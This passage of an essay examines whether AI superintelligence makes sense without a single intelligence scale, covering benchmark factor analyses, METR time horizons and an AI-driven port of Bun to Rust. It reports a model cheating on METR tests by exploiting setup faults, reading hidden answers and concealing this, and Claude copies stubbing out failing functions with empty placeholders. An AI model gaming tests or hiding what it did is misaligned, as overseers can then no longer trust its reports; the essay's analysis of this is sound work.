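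But the length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, the "universal Turing machine"). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this choice can change the ranking almost completely. For any policy that a computer could follow, there is a language in which its score is as close as you like to the highest possible score. Even a policy of doing nothing can be ranked as almost the most intelligent. To get this result, they put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

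Leike and Hutter show that the formula doesn't determine the weights, so we have to judge which environments matter. Their proof doesn't show that all weights are equally good. They say that we should consider such languages unnatural, and hardly anyone would accept a scale that rates a stone as highly intelligent.

Sensible judges will agree about some comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant, for example, that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The comparisons that depend on the weights are mostly between broad systems with different strengths, like A, B and the person in the example. Language models and people also have broad but different strengths, so the argument applies to comparisons between them, which matter most here.

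### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose giving up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and asking instead how much a given intelligence resembles ours. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is mostly more familiar to us than an octopus's. They regard AI as the strangest intelligence we have met so far, because it did not evolve and, unlike even an octopus, does not need to find food or a mate. "Strange" describes only an intelligence's relation to us, not whether it is worse. They point out that "us" also needs specifying, since people from different societies may find each other's thinking unfamiliar.

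An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for outward familiarity in speech.

This distinction helps to explain why the smarter-human picture is so tempting. A chatbot writes like a person, so we assume that it thinks like one and expect it to have a person's other abilities. If its mechanisms are different, we should expect it to fail where a person would not, as image-recognition programs do when somebody alters a picture in ways that people cannot see.

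*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper about the possibly alien minds of language models, notes that we can treat a system as radically non-human and still compare it with people in reasoning, planning or scientific ability. In the invented example, we could easily tell that System A was better than the person at mathematics and worse at reading scenes, but we ran into trouble when we tried to add the scores together.

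Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), Schneider uses the term "hyperintelligent" for two kinds of AI. One kind is superintelligence. The other is what she calls a savant system, which is far better than us at some things and far worse at others. She thinks that language models are already savant systems. (Whether human savants are a good comparison is a separate matter.)

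Schneider argues against what she calls the Standard View, that AI first becomes AGI and then quickly improves itself into a superintelligence. She defines AGI strictly here, as a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She objects that a chatbot can already write a ten-page paper in seconds, so engineers would have to "dumb down" the system to make it match us. It is hard to see why they would do that just to meet a definition. If they fix its weaknesses and leave its strengths alone, it will go from being worse than us at some things to being better than us at all of them without ever resembling us.

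If this is right, people who expect to see a humanlike machine before superintelligence arrives may never get that warning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but they think that even talk of passing the human level assumes too much. If intelligence were like the height of a mountain, every climber would pass the three-quarter mark on the way up, whatever path they took. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a definite summit or three-quarter mark.

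Schneider's warning doesn't depend on whether they are right about that. But the route she describes requires engineers to fix the weaknesses, and she is not sure they can. She suggests AI might remain weak at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

### Being better without a scale

Some people, apparently including Kelly, think that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense if there is no single scale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports on his blog Shtetl-Optimized that he and the psychologist Steven Pinker had a similar dispute about whether there is any coherent concept of superintelligence. Pinker's answer was a strong no. Aaronson gave a qualified yes, because although he couldn't define it exactly, there were things an AI could do that would convince him.

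One reason to side with Aaronson is that we can rank one system above another without weighting their abilities, if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. This is called dominance. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains it with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at all of these than the post's author, and so is vastly better at the job, however much throwing matters compared with hitting.

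We can add a System C to the example, with scores of 95 for mathematics, 95 for reading scenes and 70 for negotiation. Its total is 90 with either set of weights, which puts it ahead of the person, A and B both times. Other weights would not change this. If the three weights are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, none of them negative, and they add up to 1, then C's lead over the person is

$$55w_1 + 5w_2 + 10w_3$$

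which is never less than 5 points. A cleverer formula can't put the person ahead either, as long as doing better on one ability never lowers the total. We don't even need to measure the abilities in the same units, since all that matters is who is better at each.

Bostrom's criterion of "virtually all domains of interest" is close to dominance, and the exceptions it allows matter only if they are large or important. Suppose that System D scores 99 for mathematics, 85 for reading scenes and 95 for negotiation. It does not dominate the person, who scores 90 for reading scenes. But the person can have the higher total only if reading scenes gets more than seven eighths of the weight, and few people would accept that weighting. If D scored 0 for reading scenes, the person could have the higher total with as little as 28 per cent of the weight on it, and it would be much less clear that D was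 superintelligent.

So superintelligence can be a coherent idea even if there is no single scale of intelligence, and the expectation that AI will be better at everything may still turn out to be true or false. But the argument against the scale does weaken the smarter-human picture. Dominance doesn't rank A, B and the person against each other, so there may be no fact about when a series of systems that runs from A to C passes the human level. Someone who expects AI's abilities to rise together also can no longer defend this by saying that intelligence is one quantity.

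One agent can dominate another only relative to a list of abilities, and Leike and Hutter prove that the list cannot include everything. No policy dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any agent one can invent an environment that rewards what that agent does and punishes a rival for acting differently. For example, a quiz could end permanently and without warning at the first answer that a particular teenager would not have given. The teenager would beat a superintelligence at this quiz unless the superintelligence happened to give the same answers.

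Bostrom's phrase "of interest" excludes silly cases like this. It also brings back the complaint about human-centred standards, since we decide what is interesting. I think the complaint is fairly harmless here, because people who ask whether a machine surpasses us are asking about things they care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest".

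A reader who commented on the Princeton CITP post raised a more worrying point. We know fairly well which skills a centre fielder needs, but we may not know which skills make up intelligence. If our list is incomplete, a system could seem better than us at every skill only because nobody had tested it on one where we do better.

### Whether people will keep some advantages

Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that dominance is possible in principle but unlikely to happen. They expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. They think this difference, along with limits in data and training, makes AI very unlikely to replicate every human capacity. They therefore consider Schneider's hyperintelligence much more likely than a system that beats us at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kelly was more categorical and wrote that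 "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers always face trade-offs and can't optimise everything at once. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task.

These are predictions about what engineers will manage to build. They don't follow from the concept of intelligence, and a machine with a different architecture could still be better than us at everything. A calculator doesn't add the way we do, and we have no advantage over it at adding. Kelly's trade-offs give some reason to think a general system will do worse than a specialised one with the same resources. They give less reason to think it will do worse than a person, who is also fairly general and has only one brain.

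The plausibility of the prediction depends on how strong it is. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, and a future system has a 99 per cent chance of being better than us at each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it is better at all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Real abilities are not independent, so the actual chance is probably higher. Still, we should expect the system to be better at about 990 of them. It is therefore easy to believe that people will keep *some* advantages, but a system that was far better than us at 990 abilities out of 1,000 would presumably count as superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. To rule out such a system, Chilson and Schwitzgebel need to show that our remaining advantages will be numerous or important, and a difference in architecture is not much evidence for that.

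Even a permanent advantage over AI might not help us much. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. Humans are therefore not better than chimpanzees at everything, and by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call us smarter. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because we allow it. The comparison is weaker if people remain better at something AI systems need, such as judging which experiments are worth running, because that would give people much more bargaining power than chimpanzees get from remembering digits.

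## The view that language models are a social technology rather than minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the human scale, but they still treat a language model as an intelligence, if a strange one. Some scholars think even that is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare a language model with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people have learned. If they are right, the smarter-human picture is wrong to compare a model with a human at all, and asking how much smarter than us it is would be like asking the same about the stock market.

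Farrell and colleagues use prices as one of their main examples. A baker who buys flour doesn't need to know about the drought or the rail strike that made it more expensive, because the price sums up the effects of both in one number. Elections and official statistics similarly summarize what millions of people want or do. All these summaries are "lossy", meaning that they discard detail that can't be recovered from the summary. Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of human writing, except that people can also ask it for new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings helped to train the model.

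Such technologies rely on people to perceive a changing world and act on it, revise beliefs as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. Farrell and colleagues grant that a machine might do all this one day, since brains do, but they deny that making language models larger will produce one. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to regard the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

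Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study technology and society, reach a similar position by a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe "superintelligent" AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and discuss how people and advanced AI might divide the work between them. They are particularly interested in the pace of change. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of adopting those products and adapting to them. All of this could be true even if language models were minds, since a brilliant new employee also needs time to change a firm, so the argument about pace does little to show that a model is like a library.

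### Why a library would be uneven

On the social-technology view, the uneven abilities of language models should surprise us no more than those of a library. A research library holds far more facts than any scholar can remember, but it can't work out whether you need an umbrella. Nobody calls libraries jagged, because nobody expects a library to have a librarian's abilities.

Farrell and Shalizi also have a more specific explanation. Developers train a model to do well on average, and the average gives rare situations little weight. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training data and the model's error rate there is $e_i$, training pushes down

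$$E = \sum_i p_i e_i$$

Suppose a model has room for only one of two improvements. The first lowers the error by 1 percentage point in a situation that makes up a tenth of the data, which lowers $E$ by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points. The second lowers the error by 50 points in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data, which lowers $E$ by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 points. Training will favour the first, although a person who met the rare situation would much prefer the second. The model may also give no sign that a situation is unlike most of its training data.

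This view explains some of the gaps fairly well. Hardly anyone has written down that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, so a summary of human writing might easily leave it out. The view explains the peaks less well. The problems at a Mathematical Olympiad are new every year, and a method that does badly with anything new should do badly there too. Defenders can reply that the techniques are old even if the problems are new, and they can point to the extra training that models get on tasks a computer can mark, including mathematics. But then part of the pattern comes from what is easy to mark, and comparing models to libraries does little to explain that part.

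### How a chatbot comes to look like someone

On this view a language model is much like a library, yet people take it for an individual. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell attributes this to its fluent language, its use of "I", and the name of the field. In the 1950s John McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while his colleagues Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". Their name would probably have made people less likely to see the systems as individuals.

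Mitchell thinks that researchers reinforce the impression that a language model is an individual mind when they give it tests designed for people, such as IQ tests and the bar exam. These tests rely on assumptions about the candidate, for example that they have not memorised much of the internet. A person's good result is evidence of what else they can do, but a model's may be much weaker evidence. Giving a model the test also presupposes that there is an individual to test. When the model passes, people can compare its score with a person's, and the idea that it is an individual mind seems better supported.

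The choice of metaphor affects legal arguments as well as research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended training on copyrighted text by comparing it with his own reading of textbooks, and Mitchell points out that nobody could make that defence for a library. She expects regulation to depend on the metaphor too. Officials who see AI as a tool may regulate it like a medical device, while those who see it as an agent that might go rogue may want to limit the computing power companies can use.

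Farrell and colleagues add that people have always found it hard to think about large social systems and have turned them into characters. We talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. So people would plausibly see a mind in a chatbot whether or not it had one, but this doesn't show that it has none. People also see minds in their dogs, partly for sentimental reasons, and dogs do have minds. We have to look at what the systems do to find out whether the library is a better comparison.

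### Long tasks

A library waits for a reader. Many AI systems now work through long tasks, taking one step after another and correcting mistakes as they go. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the time that human experts need for a task. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

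$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $k$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of up to three hours.

The horizons have grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for the last of these runs from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate was anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how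 METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. It had taken advantage of faults in the test setup, dug out answers that it was not supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR regards none of those numbers as reliable. (The cheating itself is awkward for the comparison with a library, which has never tried to hide anything from its readers.)

A horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI can work alone. In a list of limitations from METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure says that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth conversation with a person, and all are tidier than most real work. Even within software, a task's length is only a rough guide to whether an AI will succeed. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of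 the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Evidence from workplaces is less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique on Ramez Naam's website, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's October figure of 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours also suggests shorter horizons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn, where staff said that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work. They saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

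Open-ended problems seem especially hard for systems that work alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models each tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem volunteers had worked on for about two years. Each run could cost up to $10,000. The two best models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while people had been spending roughly $2,500 for each per cent gained, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

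Still, the kind of task matters more than the number of hours it takes. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A system that does this has to act, see what happened, and change its approach, which is much of what Farrell and colleagues said people supply.

### The port of Bun

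*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a long AI project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in a programming language called Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these faults, but Sumner estimated that translating Bun would take three engineers about a year. Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000.

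Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he had up to 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Once a first version existed, the copies worked through about 16,000 compilation errors and then Bun's own tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

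About two minutes into the full run, one copy set aside the unfinished changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and a further command reset the files to the last saved version. Later, when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and restarted the process. The finished port introduced 19 known faults, all of which have since been fixed.

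Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to present the project favorably, but outsiders can check at least part of the result. Willison (2026) searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including some from Bun. The new version seems to be running on a great many computers.

METR probably wouldn't count the port as a single task of three engineer-years, because it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the translation was split up by file in that way. Some of the later work looks more like real debugging, because one repair exposed further faults, but Sumner divided that up too. The port is therefore better evidence of what many copies can do inside a well-designed process than of what one copy can do when pursuing a goal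 for eleven days.

### Whether a library could do this

A defender of the social-technology view can grant that no library could have ported Bun, because the view also compares language models to bureaucracies, which regularly finish enormous projects. A ministry can build a railway even though no clerk in it understands the whole plan, because its staff follow procedures for passing work from desk to desk. The port looks much like that. It had written rules, separate roles for writing and checking, and a person who chose the goal, read the output, changed the rules when something went wrong and decided when to merge the result. People had also written the tests that the copies of the model used to check whether they had succeeded.

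This reply is good for the project as a whole but weaker for the clerks. The clerks in a ministry are people, and Farrell and colleagues themselves say that social technologies depend on the abilities of the individuals who use them. In the port, copies of Claude did most of the clerks' work, including spotting a memory fault that another copy had missed. Calling the arrangement a bureaucracy doesn't tell us what kind of thing did that work.

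Defenders of this view could say instead that the model is still a summary of human writing, and that the surrounding software makes it act by running it in a loop and feeding back the results. They would be right about the bare model. But people who worry about superintelligence, or look forward to it, are thinking about the whole system, which can now do some of the things that were supposed to separate agents from libraries. The system still gets its goals mostly from people, and that difference remains important.

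The social-technology view clearly denies only one of the four expectations, that a superintelligence would be one agent with one point of view. Farrell and Shalizi warn, for example, that officials who consult a model about policy may get radically different answers depending on how they word the question. The port deliberately used a similar effect by having the same model defend the code in one role and attack it in another. A shared guide and a common set of tests kept the copies working towards one result, so people can build something that behaves a little like one agent, but they can't assume that it comes with the model.

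The view leaves the other expectations open. It gives a reason to expect failures in rare situations, including some that people find easy, but we can't use it to predict how many of those failures will remain after further training, or whether a model's abilities will improve together. It also sets no upper limit on ability. Farrell and colleagues insist that comparing models with print and markets makes the models' possible effects look larger, because those technologies transformed whole societies. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence don't rule out a system that outperforms us at everything we care about, whether it is a single mind or a bureaucracy staffed by machines.

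## Whether skill at hard tasks predicts skill at easy ones

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures, and language models follow it more closely than people do. The picture of superintelligence as a smarter human leads one to expect that a machine's abilities will rise together and that whatever is easy for us will be easy for it. The pattern in models is good evidence for the first expectation, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a machine that solves hard problems will also solve the ones we find easy.

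### How a general factor works

Suppose that four models and a person take three tests. The scores are invented.

| | Graduate science | Summarising a report | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Person | 60 | 70 | 90 |

A model that is better at science is also better at summaries and clocks, and the gaps between models keep the same proportions on every test. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and every pair of tests here has a correlation of exactly 1 across the four models. If you know that Model 3 scored 70 for science, you can work out its other scores without testing it again. One number per model therefore accounts for all the differences between the models. Statisticians call a single dimension that accounts for much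 of the variation in scores across many tests a general factor.

Real scores never fit this well, so what matters is how much of the variation the factor accounts for. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The share is 100 per cent when $r$ is 1 and falls to $1/K$, the amount a single test contributes by itself, when $r$ is 0. With five tests, $1/K$ is already 20 per cent, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from a small set of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on a wide range of tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

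### One factor across many models

Ilić and Gignac tested whether language models also have a general factor. They started with the published scores of 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. (The published version uses scores from March 2024.) They then compared these models on 12 tests covering subjects such as common sense, arithmetic, history, law and medicine.

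All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, well above the usual figure for people. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two tests of elementary mathematics. Both tests were short, so the low figure may reflect noise more than a real difference between the skills.

Some of the difference from people comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions or more, and models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less random error, which lowers correlations. The tests were also more alike than the ones psychologists give to people. None tested spatial ability, for example. Ilić and Gignac found correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, a similarly narrow set. That is closer to the models' figure but still below it. They declined to call their factor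 "artificial general intelligence", partly because they had no spatial tests.

Newer work mostly agrees with them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. It treats this result as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, rather than as evidence that models have general intelligence. It therefore argues for tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

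An earlier study of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the study's tests had an average correlation of 0.56 and its factors correlated with one another. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a way to rate the demands of test questions, cites the conflict as an example of what goes wrong when tests cover too few kinds of ability. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and nobody has assembled an equivalent set for machines.

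A general factor can also come from the calendar. If you tested children aged from five to eighteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have more of both. Similarly, old models are bad at nearly everything and new ones are good at nearly everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked how much this matters. In his data, 19 models had scores on all of five benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He then subtracted from each score what one would expect from the model's release date, so that only its lead or lag behind its contemporaries was left. The average correlation was now 0.71, and the formula gives

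$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.71}{5} \approx 0.77$$

which agrees with the 77 per cent that he reports. So even after this correction, models that are ahead of their time on one benchmark tend to be ahead on the others. Nineteen models is a small sample, but the result is close to what Ilić and Gignac found with 591.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general factor. Competition mathematics then grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. A model that was unusually good at graduate science for its overall level tended to be unusually poor at school arithmetic. The method itself produces some of this opposition. Removing what five tests have in common leaves remainders that roughly cancel out, so their average correlation must be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The groupings may still be real, because the method doesn't determine which tests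 group together. He also suggests that the general factor has weakened in the newest models, where it accounts for 64 per cent of the variation, but that figure comes from only four models.

### A single scale for all models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has built a widely used index on the assumption that one factor is enough to summarise a model's abilities. Its *Benchmark correlations* justifies this by reporting a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. A benchmark's subject therefore matters less than one might think.

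The index solves a practical problem. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to link them through models and tests that overlap. The method gives every model an ability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ on the same scale, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores together. One can write the expected score as

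$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ says how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose that $D$ is 145 and $a$ is 0.2. A model at 130 would then score about 5 per cent, and a model at 150 about 73 per cent.

Epoch AI's capabilities index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to them. The first release drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

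The index is good at showing which of two models is stronger overall, but less good at showing by how much, because the size of a step depends on the assumptions behind the formula. A forum post titled *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index also measures models at their best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's abilities, notes that when a model has taken a benchmark under several settings, Epoch uses the highest score. That is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but someone who wants to know whether it will get an easy question right needs to know how it does under ordinary conditions.

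Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component in models' benchmark scores and a much smaller one that was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at agentic tasks, in which they act through a series of steps, but bad at vision and possibly at mathematics. Two models with the same value on the index can therefore have different weaknesses.

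All this is fairly strong support for the expectation that abilities rise together. To see how strong, suppose that the scores on two tests follow bell curves and have correlation $r$. If one model beats another on the first test, the chance that it also wins on the second is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Epoch's median correlation of 0.68 between categories means that the better of two models in one category has about three chances in four of being better in another. (Epoch correlates ranks rather than scores, but this makes little difference.) For two people, with a correlation of 0.47, the chance is about two in three. So being better at programming predicts being better at reading charts more reliably for models than for people. The prediction is less reliable for two models released in the same month. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models separated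 by years differ on almost any task, which raises some of the correlations.

### Putting a person on the same scale

Models' abilities correlate more closely than people's, despite models' reputation for uneven abilities, because these studies compare models only with other models. In the invented table, the general factor accounts for all the variation between the four models, yet every model does worst on the test that the person finds easiest. Model 4, for example, scores 30 points higher than the person on science but 50 points lower on clocks.

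A correlation could not reveal this gap even in principle. To compute one, a statistician first converts each score into its distance from the average for that test:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average score of the models}}{\text{spread of the models' scores}}$$

If all four models improved by 50 points at reading clocks, their average would also rise by 50 points, and every $z$ would stay the same. The correlations would still be 1 and the factor would still account for all the variation, whether the models read clocks much worse than people or just as well. So a general factor across models shows that better models are better at most things, but not that any model has a human's pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

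The person can't be placed consistently on the models' scale. Model 4 does better than the person on the science test, so it must have the higher ability $C$, but the person does better on the clock test, so the person must have the higher $C$. No choice of difficulty or steepness removes the contradiction, because in Epoch's formula more ability always means a higher score.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this problem in real data. It places several levels of human performance on an Epoch-style scale, but concedes that this is "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models. It then replaces the single axis with four. Although it comes from a forum post, the result is useful because the analysis started with a single axis and abandoned it only after humans were added to the comparison.

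Learning about a model by comparing it with other models has a further problem. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out that the population of AI systems keeps changing, so a factor extracted from this year's models may not describe next year's. It proposes instead working out what each question demands, then estimating a system's abilities from its own successes and failures alone.

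### Where the errors fall

The simplest way to describe what a question demands is to ask people how hard it is. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models, including GPT and LLaMA, on problems such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the errors with how difficult people expected the problems to be.

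The models made more errors on problems that people thought were harder, so success at hard problems was some evidence of success at easy ones. But they made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Larger models were much better at hard problems but still not fully reliable on easy ones, and they were less likely to avoid questions they could not answer. A person who can add two ten-digit numbers can be trusted to add two-digit numbers almost without checking, but the models' answers to easy problems still had to be checked.

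Those models are now old, and the numbers would be much better today. Still, most of the models in one test in February 2026 failed the car-wash question, so errors on easy problems had not gone away. (It takes a different kind of study to find out why a particular failure happens.)

Later work rates a question's difficulty on many scales instead of one. Zhou and others developed a method called ADeLe, in which experts write scales for many abilities and a language model uses them to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A question may need a lot of knowledge but hardly any planning, for example. The method offers a way to predict errors that look strange on a single scale, because a question that people find easy overall may demand an ability the system is weak in.

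The most useful application of comparing whole profiles is in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with a high jumper. You can say whether an athlete will clear the next bar if you know that they can jump two metres and how high the bar is, but not if you only know that they have cleared 85 per cent of all attempts.

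Prunty and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks demanded each of 18 abilities. The ratings ran from 0, for no demand, to 5, for a very high one. Roughly, most adults would meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority would meet a level 5 demand. The researchers then dropped two abilities on which the raters did not agree and merged the other 16 into eight, because many questions demanded several of them at once.

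They then gave the questions to six systems from Google and OpenAI. For a question that needed only one ability, their model of success would amount to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + c - D)}}$$

where $c$ is the system's level on that ability, $D$ is the question's demand, and $\alpha$ is a constant that all the systems share. When a question needs several abilities, the formula gives extra weight to the one on which the system falls furthest short. This seems sensible, because someone with an excellent memory who can't work out what happens when a box tips over will still get the question about the box wrong.

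All six systems had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. On average they scored highest on semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts), at 5.59, followed by social cognition and language, at just over 4. They scored 1.99 on planning actions, 1.22 on instrumental reasoning (which includes working out what one can do with an object) and 0.29 on object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). If we set $\alpha$ to zero for illustration, a typical system has an 83 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that demands level 4 of semantic memory, but a 15 per cent chance on one that demands level 2 of object permanence, even though the second question is rated as easier.

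That comparison needs a large qualification because, as Prunty and colleagues warn, a level 4 demand on one ability is not equivalent to a level 4 demand on another. If the memory scale has smaller steps than the object permanence scale, every system will seem to have more memory than object permanence, and so will every person. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the six systems share could therefore come partly from the scales. Ruling this out would require measuring people on the same scales, which the researchers say they would like to do but have not yet done.

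The differences between systems are more trustworthy, because they compare systems on the same ability. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not much better than the rest at knowledge or language. Its largest lead was in planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next system 2.37. This fits the results on general factors rather well. A better model tends to be better at most things, but some abilities improve much more than others, so the weakest may not improve when overall ability rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still poor at object permanence and instrumental reasoning.

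The tests limit these conclusions too. Almost all the questions were in writing, and the systems had no tools or external memory. A program that records where objects are could make up for much of a model's weakness at tracking them. The estimates for object permanence and instrumental reasoning were also hard to separate from those for other abilities, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

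### A comparison that includes people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same questions. It tested 18 language models on 15 functions related to awareness in a practical sense, including judging one's own confidence, guessing what somebody else believes, and planning as a situation changes. Twelve high-school students, twelve doctoral students and twelve engineers answered a selection of 153 questions.

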